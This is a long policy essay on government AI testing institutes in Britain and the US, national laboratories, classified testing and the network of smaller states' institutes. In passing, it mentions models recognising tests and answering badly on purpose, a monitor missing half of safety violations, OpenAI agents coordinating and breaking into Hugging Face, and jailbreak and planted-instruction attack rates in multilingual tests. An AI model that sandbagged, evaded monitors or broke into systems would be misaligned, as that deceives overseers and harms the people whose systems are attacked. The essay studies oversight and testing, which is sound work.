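AISI tests Google DeepMind's models and is also the company's research partner, which is a structural conflict of interest. Still, AISI's public record does not look like that of a captured body. It has published its successful attacks on companies' safeguards, and its directors told the prime minister that nobody knows how to make models behave reliably.

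Capture would matter most in an intermediate world, where an honest finding can lead to a fix. By itself, capture only removes benefits the institute would otherwise have brought. It would leave the public worse off than having no institute only if the softened findings also made people less cautious.

### Political control of findings and models

Politicians can hide findings that embarrass them and publish those that suit them. The US center stayed silent about American models while it continued to assess Chinese ones, which could have the same effect whatever the motive.

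Officials who control early access to models can also use it to reward companies they like. While a government tests a model before release, somebody has to decide who else may use it. Early access is valuable. A bank that gets a model skilled at finding software flaws can repair its systems before criminals have the same tool, and a software firm can build a product before its competitors do.

The Trump administration took on this role in the summer of 2026. On 26 June, at the administration's request, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 Sol to about 20 government-approved customers, whom it did not name. The same day, the government let Anthropic offer Mythos 5 again to a small group of network defenders and infrastructure companies. There was some logic to this, since a few vetted defenders pose less risk than the general public. But AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved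 customers* (2026) notes that Fable 5, which Anthropic had presented as the safer version, stayed offline. Miller's *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026) reports that the government lifted the remaining controls four days later, after a Commerce Department review.

OpenAI described the arrangement as temporary and said it should not become the "long-term default". Three weeks later CNBC reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that the White House was now dictating which companies could use the newest models (republished by ChinaTechNews as *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026). In the same story, a White House official denied that it approves private companies' releases. Anthropic and OpenAI had previously chosen the members of their own early-access schemes, Project Glasswing and Daybreak.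 Constantin wrote that both lists now needed government approval under a programme called Gold Eagle, although the White House said participation was voluntary. The Information reported in *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* that companies badly wanted to become "trusted partners", but people outside the administration did not understand how the scheme worked.

Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, complained that appointees were deciding company by company: "No law. No process. No oversight." The administration's treatment of Anthropic had already raised suspicion, as in Combs (2026), *Is Trump using national security as excuse to punish Anthropic?* Egan (2026), a former legal adviser at the National Security Council and the State Department, called the export controls "unprecedented" in *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*.

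Anthropic said that the government's letter gave no details of the danger. It understood that officials were worried about a way around Fable's safeguards, but the demonstration it reviewed had turned up only a few minor, known flaws. Lawrence (2026) reported in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* that a senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" in dealing with vulnerabilities. Alex Stamos, a security expert at Stanford University, told reporters that almost nobody in the field saw a factual basis for the action.

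These reports establish that officials had the opportunity to favour some companies over others and that nobody outside could check whether they did. None of the reports names a company that the administration refused for political reasons.

The center's expertise was probably not the cause. Its testers seem to have had little say, and a government with no institute could have used export law the same way. Experts with more influence might have made officials explain what the danger was. But testing before release creates a waiting period that politicians can exploit. The American official who defended keeping new models from AISI told Politico in September that this had been the policy "with every new frontier model", Kelly reports. So one country's testing can directly reduce what another country's institute can do.

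Favouritism is most dangerous if alignment is easy, because when models reliably do what their users want, officials who choose the users also choose who gains wealth and power. If alignment is hard, a government that wanted to halt AI development would need to show other countries and its own voters why a halt was necessary, so suppressing findings would be most dangerous in that case.

### Speeding up development

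A finding meant as a warning can also make governments want the capability it describes. When AISI and the American institute jointly tested a version of Claude, they found it better than any earlier model they had tried at software tasks that could speed up AI research. That result might convince one minister that AI development should be slowed and make another want the model for the country's own laboratories. Britain's original taskforce had both aims, and the White House told AP in November that Trump would ensure "continued U.S. leadership on SI".

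An institute also does free work for companies. If it finds a fault in a week that would have taken the company's staff a month, the company can release the model sooner. TIME observes that AISI, which cannot make companies act, could look like "a taxpayer-funded helper" for firms releasing dangerous products.

Even without an institute, though, governments have many reasons to want more AI, including economic growth and military power. Trump's enthusiasm does not seem to come from the center, whose advice officials seldom sought. In Britain, AISI's directors instead helped persuade Burnham to call for international limits.

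AISI also hired researchers away from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Hiring someone who was making models more capable would slow development a little, but Irving and Leung had worked on safety and governance. If 60 of AISI's first 100 technical staff would otherwise have done equally useful safety work elsewhere, AISI would have added the work of only 40 people. That would make it less valuable, but not harmful on balance unless the staff would have done much more good inside the companies.

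There is less evidence for acceleration of AI development than for any of the other harms. Acceleration would do the most damage if alignment is hard, because it would leave less time to arrange a halt, but it might even be welcome if alignment is easy.

### Whether harm could outweigh the benefits

On the earlier illustrative scale, the easy and intermediate worlds add 0.1 × 4 + 0.3 × 5 = 1.9 points to the pessimist's expected value for state capacity. The pessimist gives a hard world a 60% chance, so the total would turn negative only if state capacity's value in that world fell below −1.9 ÷ 0.6, or about −3.2. For the moderate, who gives a hard world only a 20% chance, that value would have to fall below −19, far outside the range of the illustration.

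If an institute does harm only in a hard world, the whole investment is therefore unlikely to be a mistake, except for someone who is already pessimistic. But it takes much less harm to undermine the premise that an institute does no serious harm in any world. Without legal powers or agreements behind it, an institute may do almost no good in a hard world, and a modest amount of false reassurance would then make it harmful on balance. The premise is reasonable for an institute that publishes its results and explains what its tests missed, but doubtful for one that reports in secret while companies are free to mention that it tested their models.

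### Rules that would reduce the harm

| Remedy | Main harm it addresses | AISI | US center |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to publish results | Suppression, softened findings | Publishes often, but chooses what to withhold | None; White House stopped reports on American models |
| Disclosure of test limits | False reassurance | Explains limits in its published reports | Did so for Kimi K3, a Chinese model |
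| Conflict-of-interest rules | Capture | General civil service rules | General federal ethics rules |
| Independent funding and leadership | Capture, political pressure | No; part of a government department | No; the White House removed a director within days |
| Published rules for early access | Favouritism | Does not choose who gets models | None published; the White House runs the scheme |

A publication rule could require the institute to publish a summary of every test within a fixed time after the model's release. The institute would leave out details that help attackers, but would have to record what it withheld and who asked it to. ABC News offers a comparison with car safety, where American government researchers crash cars into walls, publish the data and use it to set national standards. Car makers cannot keep their products from those researchers, but an AI company that disliked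 a publication rule could stop sharing its models. A duty to publish would therefore work best with a legal right of access to models.

To disclose a test's limits, an institute would report how long testers had, which version of the model they saw, what they could not examine and how often the model's output suggested it had detected a test. According to All Tech Is Human, AISI keeps some methods confidential so that developers cannot prepare for them. AISI can still describe what a test left out without revealing the questions. Its agreements could also require companies to state these limits whenever they cite a test.

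To limit conflicts of interest, an institute could keep new recruits off their former employer's models, make them sell their shares, and set a waiting period before they join a company whose models they have tested. If the rules are too strict, hardly anyone with the right experience could take the job. Keeping recruits away from particular models sacrifices much less expertise than excluding everyone who has worked for a developer.

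Lawfare describes how the US Federal Reserve protects its funding and leadership from presidents. It is funded by interest from government securities rather than yearly grants from Congress. Its leaders serve staggered 14-year terms, and a president can remove them only for cause. An AI institute with the same protection could publish bad news more safely, but it might lose the closeness to government that got AISI's directors a hearing from Burnham. AISI also accepts company money for its alignment grants, and it could end that dependence without a change in the law.

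Relying on private testers instead would not remove these conflicts. LawAI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* finds the same problem when companies choose their own auditors. The paper proposes requiring developers to buy liability insurance, so that insurers lose their own money if their assessments are wrong. That could work for thefts, outages and other losses an insurer can pay for. It would help much less if alignment is hard, because the worst losses could exceed any insurer's capital and premiums would not reflect them.

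## National laboratories and classified testing

Any rule requiring test results to be published needs exceptions, because some results would help people build weapons. A tester has to know how a nuclear bomb works to judge whether a model gives useful advice about one, and most people in the United States with that knowledge work in or with the national laboratories. The laboratories are also older and far larger than any AI safety institute, so some lawmakers and researchers want them to do more of the government's AI testing.

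### What a national laboratory is

A national laboratory is a large research centre that a government owns and pays for, usually to do work that is too big, dangerous or secret for a university. The US Energy Department has 17, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *DOE Accelerates AI Research to Defend Critical Infrastructure*. Los Alamos designs nuclear weapons, while Oak Ridge in Tennessee is better known for supercomputers and materials science. Most of their scientists work for the university, company or nonprofit that runs the laboratory under a long contract, so they are not civil servants.

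Some tests must be done in a national laboratory for legal reasons. Under the Atomic Energy Act, information about the design of nuclear weapons is secret from the moment it exists, even if its author has never worked for the government. A company that wrote an answer key for questions about bomb design could be creating documents it has no right to hold. Biology is more open, but governments keep secret much of what old weapons programmes learned about the steps they failed to master.

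Some tests on dangerous subjects can still be public. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that Scale, which supplies data and tests to AI developers, published a benchmark called DualChem in October 2026. Scale made it in partnership with the US center to help agencies judge models' risks in chemistry. Anyone can learn from a public benchmark, but developers may train on its questions by accident, and it has to leave out any question whose answer would help someone poison people.

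### A classified test from start to finish

Neither the US center nor the laboratories have published a full account of a classified test, though official descriptions include some of the steps. The example here uses invented details for the rest.

Suppose officials want to know whether a new model would help someone make a biological weapon. Laboratory scientists write 40 questions based on the points where past weapons programmes went wrong. The answers to 30 are in published research, and the answers to the other 10 are only in classified records. Colleagues who did not write the questions then try them to catch mistakes in the marking scheme.

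The scientists cannot type secret questions into the company's website, because even a question can reveal which step matters. They need the model on computers cut off from the internet, so the company has to trust the government with its most valuable property. The agreements that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed with the US center in May 2026 allow testing in classified environments, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers also often supply versions with safeguards weakened or removed. Testers want these versions because they cannot tell what a model knows when its safeguards make it refuse to answer.

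The laboratory then compares the model's answers with those of its predecessor and of trained biologists who can search the internet.

| | Published answers (30) | Secret answers (10) |
|---|---|---|
| Biologists with internet search | 26 | 1 |
| Last year's model | 24 | 1 |
| New model | 27 | 4 |

An open institute could ask only the first 30 questions. It would conclude that the new model is slightly better than a biologist with a search engine, which would cause little concern. The secret questions show that the model can now work out three more steps that used to stop people.

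Cleared officials can read the full results of a classified test. Most of the company's staff have no clearance, so the company may learn only that its model is too helpful about one stage of production, and the public probably learns nothing. The company's engineers cannot reproduce a failure they are not allowed to see, which makes it harder to fix. They may have to make the model refuse a wide range of questions, including some from vaccine researchers.

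No model can have seen secret questions in training. Secrecy does not prevent evaluation awareness, however, because forty questions about weapons, on a machine with no internet connection, look very much like a test. If alignment is hard, a model might answer badly on purpose, so a low score would be poor evidence that it lacks the knowledge.

### The TRAINS taskforce

The US center knows how to test models but does not hold the weapons secrets. The Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) taskforce is meant to bring it together with agencies that do. The Biden administration formed the taskforce in November 2024, with the center, then called the AI Safety Institute, as chair. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists the founding members: the Defense Department, including the NSA; the Energy Department and ten of its laboratories; the Department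 of Homeland Security; and the National Institutes of Health. They were to jointly develop tests, assess risks and conduct exercises attacking models.

TRAINS continued under the new president and grew. By May 2026 it had participants from more than 10 agencies, and the center had completed over 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. In a March presentation, NIST (2026) described the center as the hub for testing across government and said that TRAINS passes findings to national security agencies. NIST listed computer attacks, chemistry and biology as subjects of the center's national security tests, but not nuclear weapons. The Energy Department's nuclear agency may handle that subject itself, since it already works directly with at least one AI company.

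The quality of the taskforce's work is hard to judge. NIST's public descriptions list its members and aims but include no findings or examples of decisions that changed because of its work.

### The filter for nuclear questions

The nuclear filter is a better-documented case of government secrets improving a company's product. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department responsible for nuclear weapons, began testing Anthropic's models in April 2024. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (21 August 2025) reported that the NNSA and Anthropic had also built the filter, a tool to recognise dangerous conversations.

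According to Anthropic, NNSA staff spent a year attacking Claude models in a secure environment, then drew up a list of signs that someone is asking about nuclear weapons rather than nuclear energy, medicine or policy. NNSA set the list's secrecy level so that Anthropic's staff could read it. Anthropic then used the list to build a classifier, an AI system that labels conversations much as a spam filter labels email.

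NNSA could not reveal its secrets and Anthropic did not want to hand over its users' conversations, so they tested the classifier on artificial prompts, more than 300 of them according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. Anthropic generated the prompts from examples NNSA supplied, and NNSA checked whether the classifier's labels were right.

The classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts, flagged none of the harmless ones, and labeled 96.2% of all prompts correctly. Its only errors were the 5.2% of harmful prompts that it missed, which made up 3.8% of all prompts. Nearly three-quarters of the prompts must therefore have been harmful (3.8 ÷ 5.2 ≈ 0.73). If there were about 300 prompts in total, only about 80 were harmless, and a classifier with a true false-alarm rate of almost 4% could still have flagged none of them.

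That matters because nearly all real conversations are harmless. Suppose that 100 in every million conversations about nuclear subjects are dangerous, and that the classifier wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It would catch about 95 dangerous conversations and flag about 10,000 harmless ones, so fewer than one flag in a hundred would be correct.

The classifier produced some false alarms when Anthropic tried it on real conversations. News from the Middle East led people to discuss nuclear weapons, and the classifier flagged some of these conversations. A second tool, which reviews flagged conversations in groups, identified them as discussion of current events. The classifier also flagged Anthropic's own testers, who did not know it was running, but they were using deliberately alarming prompts, which a careful spy would avoid.

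In August 2025 the classifier was experimental and monitored a percentage of Claude's traffic. Anthropic planned to share the method with other developers through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. It is unclear whether Anthropic uses the classifier in the same form on its 2026 models. Such a filter cannot prevent misuse of open-weight models, because users can leave it out. Still, NNSA applied some of its knowledge in a commercial product without revealing the underlying secrets, which a private tester could not have done.

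### Oak Ridge and its British counterpart

Oak Ridge National Laboratory set up its Center for AI Security Research in September 2023 (Ballard (2023), *ORNL launches new Center for AI Security Research*), two months before Britain and the United States announced their institutes. Most of the center's work concerns how an enemy could fool or break an AI system, such as one that reads satellite images or steers a drone. Its tool Lantern lets researchers try out such attacks interactively. In March 2026 it introduced Photon, which searches models for weaknesses on a very large scale (Jamison (2026), *ORNL Develops Photon Framework to Detect AI Vulnerabilities at Scale*). The laboratory's *Securing the Future of Artificial Intelligence* presents access to Frontier, the first computer to exceed a billion billion calculations a second, as one of the center's main strengths.

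That much computing power could help testers find rare faults. To have a 95% chance of seeing a fault that appears once in 10,000 runs, a tester needs about 30,000 runs. These would cost about $5 million at $168 each, the median cost of an attack by GPT-6.2 Astra on AISI's hardest network. A laboratory with spare computing power could do this more cheaply, but it can run a model on its own machines only if it has the weights. Companies refused to give their models' weights to British officials in 2023. Until companies are more willing to share them, Oak Ridge's supercomputer will be most useful for testing open-weight models.

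Britain's Laboratory for AI Security Research (LASR) is much smaller. A minister announced it at a NATO conference in November 2024 with £8.2 million of government money (LASR (2024)). That initial grant was less than a third of what AISI's Alignment Project later awarded in its first round. Sims reported in *Security Matters* magazine that LASR's partners included GCHQ, the defence ministry's research laboratory, AISI, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, and that the government wanted industry to add money.

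LASR is a partnership rather than a laboratory like the American national laboratories. Its website advertises an online community and a shared workspace in east London for members, and announces joint research with Cisco, GCHQ and the NCSC in the north-west of England. The site lists no current budget or results. If Britain needs to test a model against real weapons secrets, it will have to do so inside GCHQ or the defence laboratories, with AISI supplying the people who understand models.

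### The executive order of 2 June 2026

The Trump administration's order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, put the security agencies in charge of part of the government's testing. It gave the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days to develop secret benchmarks of how well AI models can carry out computer attacks, and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides which models pass it, after consulting other officials.

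The same agencies had to design a voluntary scheme with the developers. A company can ask whether its model is covered and, if it is, give the government access for up to 30 days before anyone else outside the company gets it. The government and the company then choose "trusted partners" for early access, such as firms that run critical infrastructure. Under the order, none of this authorises compulsory licensing.

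NIST, and through it the US center, has only a consulting role in this process. The order does not name the Energy Department, although ten of its laboratories had joined TRAINS. The order also covers only skill at computer attacks. A model that gave excellent help with a biological weapon, or that pursued aims of its own, would not reach the threshold unless it was also good at hacking.

A national security memorandum four days later told the defence and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster but test it rigorously. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, sees both documents as a retreat from the administration's hands-off approach, and attributes this partly to rogue behaviour by models and the hacking skill of Claude Mythos.

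#### The unpublished framework

An official confirmed on 3 August that the administration had finished the framework on time, but gave no details (CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (2026)). The next day, White House staff went through it with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others. Three people familiar with the discussions said there were no plans to publish it, and companies that were not invited remained uninformed (Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026)). The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, CBS News reported.

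Some of the framework's contents leaked. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reported that it covers closed models that are state of the art and present national security risks, but a person familiar with the briefing said that nobody had clearly defined either condition. Open-weight models, including the Chinese models that most worry US officials, appear to be exempt. The government asked for models as close to launch as possible, and a mixed group of officials, rather than a single agency, would review them.

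During the review, the model would sit in a high-security environment, and the developer's staff would have limited access to it. If this description is right, the framework would briefly restrict companies' internal use of their most advanced models, which no pre-release test does. But the restriction would begin only when a model was almost ready to sell. OpenAI's agents began coordinating in early May, during tests of an unreleased model, about two months before they broke into Hugging Face.

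Critics from different camps dislike the secrecy. Americans for Responsible Innovation wrote that a rulebook "doesn't work" if only technology companies know what is in it. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which favours light regulation, called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime". On 3 September, Hale (2026) reported a lawsuit against federal agencies amid allegations that the framework could hide corruption (*Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*). No public evidence supports those allegations, but the secrecy makes them hard to refute.

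Keeping the test questions secret is easy to justify. The case for keeping the exact threshold secret is weaker, though a developer who knew it could keep a model just below it. It is hard to see what an attacker would gain from knowing how long a review lasts, who conducts it or how a company becomes a trusted partner. Secrecy about testing predates this administration. The Congressional Research Service notes that NIST's earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency either.

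#### The Federation of American Scientists' critique

The NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, and nobody outside the agency has both the access and the expertise to catch its mistakes. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (October 2026) argued that this weakens the scheme's credibility. It also criticized the lack of published qualifications for trusted partners.

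The federation's proposed remedy is to bring in federally funded research and development centres, a legal category that includes most national laboratories. The Defense Department would appoint some of them, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, to assess models. Officials with security clearances would still make the final decision, much as officials do when outside assessors check a cloud service before agencies use it. NIST would publish criteria for trusted partners. The federation concedes that another layer of review takes time and money, but considers this manageable because the centres already have secure buildings, technical staff and defence contracts.

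This would mostly stop companies from choosing their own assessors, because the centres' contracts restrict outside work and the centres do not depend on developers for money. The centres are much less independent of the government. The NSA is part of the Defense Department, which would appoint the assessors and already pays for much of their work. An assessor who repeatedly told the NSA that its benchmark was wrong would be criticising an important customer. Another cleared team could still catch honest errors, which are probably more common than dishonest ones.

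### Whether laboratories are a more durable home

Oak Ridge dates from 1943, and the laboratories' work on weapons and energy has outlasted many changes of government. The US center had about $15 million in 2026 and lost a director after four days. A small AI team inside a laboratory can share the laboratory's buildings, computers and security staff, and is less visible to politicians looking for cuts. Both Oak Ridge's AI security center and the US center were still producing new tools in 2026, but three years is too short a record to show which is safer from cuts.

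A laboratory's age is also weak evidence that its AI skills will last. A physicist with 30 years' experience is valuable because knowledge of how to build a bomb changes slowly, but knowledge of frontier models goes out of date within months. A laboratory could keep its AI team for decades and still lose its expertise if the team no longer had access to the newest models.

The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* argues that a federally funded centre, unlike an ordinary government office, can compete with industry for the same staff. It recommends creating one for the Commerce Department to measure AI and set standards. Staff would still need security clearances for classified work, however. These can take many months and are normally open only to American citizens, which rules out a large share of the world's AI researchers.

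The laboratories' biggest shortcoming is that they have little visible expertise in alignment. Oak Ridge's center describes its subject as attacks on AI systems, so it studies what an enemy could do to a model rather than what the model might do unprompted. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory's two representatives to TRAINS were an applied research psychologist who led work on AI literacy and the head of the laboratory's investment in generative AI (PNNL (2024)). They may be very good at judging whether a model is fit for use, but neither role is alignment research. A laboratory could hire alignment researchers, as AISI did, though they are scarce.

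Secrecy is also a poor fit for alignment research. In one of AISI's monitoring tests, a leading model missed half the safety violations. Unlike a weapon recipe, which becomes more dangerous as more people read it, this finding became more useful as more developers read it. If a laboratory had classified it, other companies might have gone on trusting monitors with the same weakness. A government also could not use secret findings to persuade the voters and foreign governments whose support a halt would need.

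National laboratories are most useful if alignment is easy and the main danger is people with weapons. They add least if alignment is moderately difficult, because open research does the most good in that case. If alignment is hard, they could help verify a halt to AI development. American laboratories have decades of experience monitoring nuclear agreements, and Oak Ridge studies the weaknesses of AI used in that monitoring. Nobody has yet adapted these monitoring methods to data centres on the scale a halt would require.

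### Moving AI testing to the Energy Department

The most ambitious proposal is to make the Energy Department the government's main tester. In September 2025 senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would create a testing programme there and require developers of the most advanced systems to take part. In 2026 some House members held preliminary discussions about moving the US center to the Energy, Defense or State Department, according to Transformer. They wanted to move it out of Commerce because of that department's focus on growth, and the Energy Department had national security resources and a supercomputing agreement with AI companies. The bill before the House Science Committee asked only for a study of moving the center out of NIST, and would keep it within Commerce.

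A less drastic plan would leave the center where it is and give the laboratories a formal role in setting rules. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that NIST, the Energy Department's laboratories, and the security and health agencies sort AI models into hazard levels, each with required safeguards that federal examiners inside the companies would check. The levels would cover loss of control as well as weapons and cyberattacks. The plan is based on the Energy Department's system for nuclear sites.

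The comparison with nuclear sites fails on measurement. An inspector can categorise a nuclear building largely by adding up the radioactive material inside. Nobody has a comparable measure of how likely a model is to escape human control, so the highest levels of a hazard scale would depend on tests that a model may recognise as tests. The scale would work better for weapons and hacking, where testers can at least measure what a cooperative model can do.

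Lori Trahan, who is sponsoring a separate bill on frontier AI, told Nolan that AI governance "belongs in a civilian agency" where people can see and question it. The Energy Department is formally a civilian agency, but its value for testing would come from the people who work on its most secret programmes. Moving the whole US center there could make more of the center's work secret. TRAINS already offers a way to use the laboratories' classified knowledge while keeping alignment research public, provided that the center, which chairs it, is free to publish.

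Moving the center to the Energy Department would not protect it from the White House either. The president can dismiss the energy secretary, just like the commerce secretary, so a president could still remove the center's director or stop its reports.

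## What smaller states' institutes add

Smaller states' institutes could preserve some public expertise if a large institute is cut or silenced. A US president can silence the US center, but not an institute in Singapore or Canada. Smaller institutes could also test models in languages that few British or American testers speak, check other institutes' results, and specialise in neglected problems. The main objection is that they lack access to unreleased models and mostly repeat one another's work.

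### The institutes and their network

*What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries* (Wählisch, 2026) lists institutes in Australia, Canada, France, India, Japan, Kenya, South Korea and Singapore, as well as those of Britain, the United States and the European Union. Germany decided in June 2026 to create its own, but by September it had not decided exactly what the institute would do or which city it would be in.

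Ten of these bodies, all except the Indian and German ones, form an international network that began in San Francisco in November 2024. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Mission Statement* (2024) describes its members as technical organisations that help governments understand the risks of advanced AI and suggest ways to reduce them. In late 2025 the members renamed the network the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The government said the new name reflected a new focus on the science of testing. The change probably also made membership easier for the Trump administration, which had already removed "safety" from its own institute's name.

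The network's members share translations, test tasks, software and advice on methods. They completed their first guide, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), in July 2026. According to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the guide advises outside testers on how to choose a test, make results comparable, get a model's best performance and keep useful logs. The network's published work includes no arrangement for giving one member access to an unreleased model that another is testing.

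The number of people credited in the reports on the joint tests gives some idea of the institutes' size, though the reports do not include total staff numbers.

| Body | People credited in the 2025 agent test | Main work in the joint tests |
|---|---|---|
| Australia | 14 | Ran its own tests in Mandarin and of hacking skill |
| Singapore | 12 | Led or co-led all three; supplied the testing software Moonshot |
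| Canada | 9 | Translated and analysed Cantonese, Farsi and Telugu |
| South Korea | 7 | Tested how a model's size and settings affect its safety |
| France | 6 | Supplied hacking tasks and tried other scoring instructions |
| Kenya | 4 | Wrote ten fraud tasks; translated and analysed Kiswahili |
| EU AI Office | 4 | Ran hacking tests |
| Japan | 3 | Co-led the language test; translated a Japanese set of prompts into ten languages |

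That makes 59 people across eight bodies, many of whom presumably had other work, while AISI alone has more than 100 technical staff.

As a regulator, the EU AI Office can demand information from developers of general-purpose models and examine the models itself, and developers who refuse risk fines. In the joint tests, it worked much like any other member. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025) notes that the Office was one of three members to run the hacking tests.

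### What the joint tests found

The network has published three joint tests. Their main purpose was to compare methods, so the members mostly used models that anyone could download.

| Test | Models | Tasks | Languages | Scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, November 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B | School maths, reading comprehension, general knowledge | 14, for general knowledge only | Comparison with known answers |
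| Language test, February 2025 | Mistral Large, Gemma 2 27B | Up to 699 prompts per language on privacy, crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks | 10 | One AI judge, checked by people |
| Agent test, July 2025: fraud and data leaks | Two unnamed models, one of them open-weight | 156 per language | 9 | Two AI judges, checked by people |
| Agent test, July 2025: hacking | Two unnamed open models | 119, with ten attempts at each | Not compared | Whether the agent solved the task |

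#### Three teams, one model

In the pilot, American, British and Singaporean testers gave the same maths problems to the same model. The Americans found that it answered 96.4% correctly, the British 94.8% and the Singaporeans 89.9%. Singapore AI Safety Institute's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) reports that the teams then compared their code and records, and traced the gap to differences in how their software picked out the final answer and how much room it gave the model to reason. Singapore's corrected figure was 96.2%, which means the error rate it first measured was more than twice the corrected one.

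On the reading test, the model scored 82.7 when the American institute ran it, 77.5 for Singapore's and 73.3 for Britain's. None of them had made a mistake. The scores differed partly because the American institute had put more work into its instructions to the model. A score therefore reflects the tester's effort as well as the model's ability, and a government that sees only one institute's score can't separate the two.

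#### Safety in ten languages

For the language test, the institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts and counted how often each model gave a safe and relevant answer. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports averages of 85.1% for one model and 73.7% for the other. Scores were usually slightly lower in other languages than in English. The gap was largest for jailbreaks. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one model handled only about half of them acceptably. In Japan's own run, attacks using planted instructions succeeded against one model 63.7% of the time in Japanese and 26.3% in English. But on privacy, both models did worse in English than in some other languages.

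The AI judge disagreed with human reviewers in 18.9% of Japanese cases and 15% of Telugu ones. These rates understate how often it missed harm. In one set of 400 Japanese answers, people found 81 unacceptable, and the judge caught only 41 of them. It raised no false alarms, so relying on it alone would have put the share of harmful answers at 10% instead of 20%. Across the languages, many of the harmful answers that judges missed opened with a warning and then gave the harmful information anyway.

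#### Agents that fail safely

The agent test gave models simulated tools, such as email and banking software, and three kinds of task. In the first, the user openly asked for something criminal. In the second, the user made an innocent request, but a file or website the agent had to read contained hidden malicious instructions. In the third, the user made an innocent request that could easily go wrong, such as posting a list of tweets when one contained a password.

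*Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that one model passed 46% of the tasks on average and the other 23%. These rates were lower than in the language test, although the models and tasks differed. A low pass rate did not always mean that a model was dangerous, because an agent could also fail by botching a harmless task, which happened about 30% of the time in English. The AI judges disagreed with people in 15% to 41% of cases, most often in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili.

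One Canadian finding bears directly on alignment. On tasks that involved handling sensitive information, the weaker model's pass rate was 8 percentage points higher in Farsi than in English. The Canadian team examined the agents' actions and found that they were less competent in Farsi, not more careful, though a tester who saw only the score could have concluded the opposite. The agents often began a harmful task and then failed to operate the translated tools. The team expects models to become less safe in Farsi as they become more capable.

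The hacking tests showed that how a test is run can distort its results. A search of the records found signs of faulty test computers, such as missing files, in 40% of one model's failed attempts and 13% of the other's. For roughly half of the tasks in the easier set, each model succeeded in some attempts and failed in others, so a single attempt at each task would have been a poor guide to the model's ability.

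Doubling the agents' budget from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens produced almost no extra successes, and most of the gains came before 1 million. Seah and colleagues warned that stronger models might behave differently, and within a year Claude Mythos Preview was still making progress at 100 million tokens. An institute that studies only older models can learn lessons about method that no longer hold for the newest ones. This is the strongest evidence in the joint tests for the objection about access.

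### Languages and local uses

Early access matters least for testing languages and local uses, because most fraudsters use models already on the market. Such tests also duplicate little of what AISI and the US center do. Kenya's tasks covered phishing and impersonation, and its staff could judge whether an answer in Kiswahili would help a criminal.

Native speakers notice problems that translation software misses. One English prompt asked a model to "forge" handwriting, but the Malay version used a word for "copy", which turned a request for help with a crime into a fairly innocent one. Some Telugu answers were so garbled that reviewers marked them harmless. The network also has a gap in its coverage because India is not a member, so Canadian staff analysed Telugu in the language test and Singaporean staff analysed Hindi in the agent test.

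It is less clear that this work needs a state institute. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) describes AfroBench, a set of tests from an African research community that covers 64 African languages. The two later tests by the institutes' network covered only one African language, Kiswahili. *UbuntuGuard* (2026) found that English-only tests overstate how well safety filters work in African languages. The problem may also shrink as models improve. In the child-safety tests of *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI* (2026), small models did much worse in Urdu than in English, and somewhat worse in Hindi, where stronger models held up better.

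A state institute could keep testing models from year to year. AfroBench depended on temporary computing credits from Google and OpenAI, so its team might be unable to test next year's models. Kenya's institute has a permanent team and a lasting mandate, but Adan and colleagues found no record that it has its own computing power. Singapore ran Kenya's tasks and set the scoring rules, and the AI judges then did especially badly in Kiswahili. The people best placed to notice those errors had little control over the scoring. Adan and colleagues also found no record of Kenya or Canada running a model in any joint test, though they caution that the reports may be incomplete and that both countries may have chosen their roles.

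A lack of better hardware may not be Kenya's main obstacle. Sunbird AI, a Ugandan organisation, used high-end chips for only about 20 hours in a study of speech recognition for African languages. Kenya would also need direct access to the models and a say in how the network scores them.

Language testing is most valuable if alignment is easy, because people will misuse obedient systems in every language. It still helps if alignment is moderately difficult, because developers can fix a safeguard or an AI judge that fails in Japanese. If alignment is hard, language testing adds little, because a system that nobody can control is about equally dangerous in English and Kiswahili.

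### Checking one another's results

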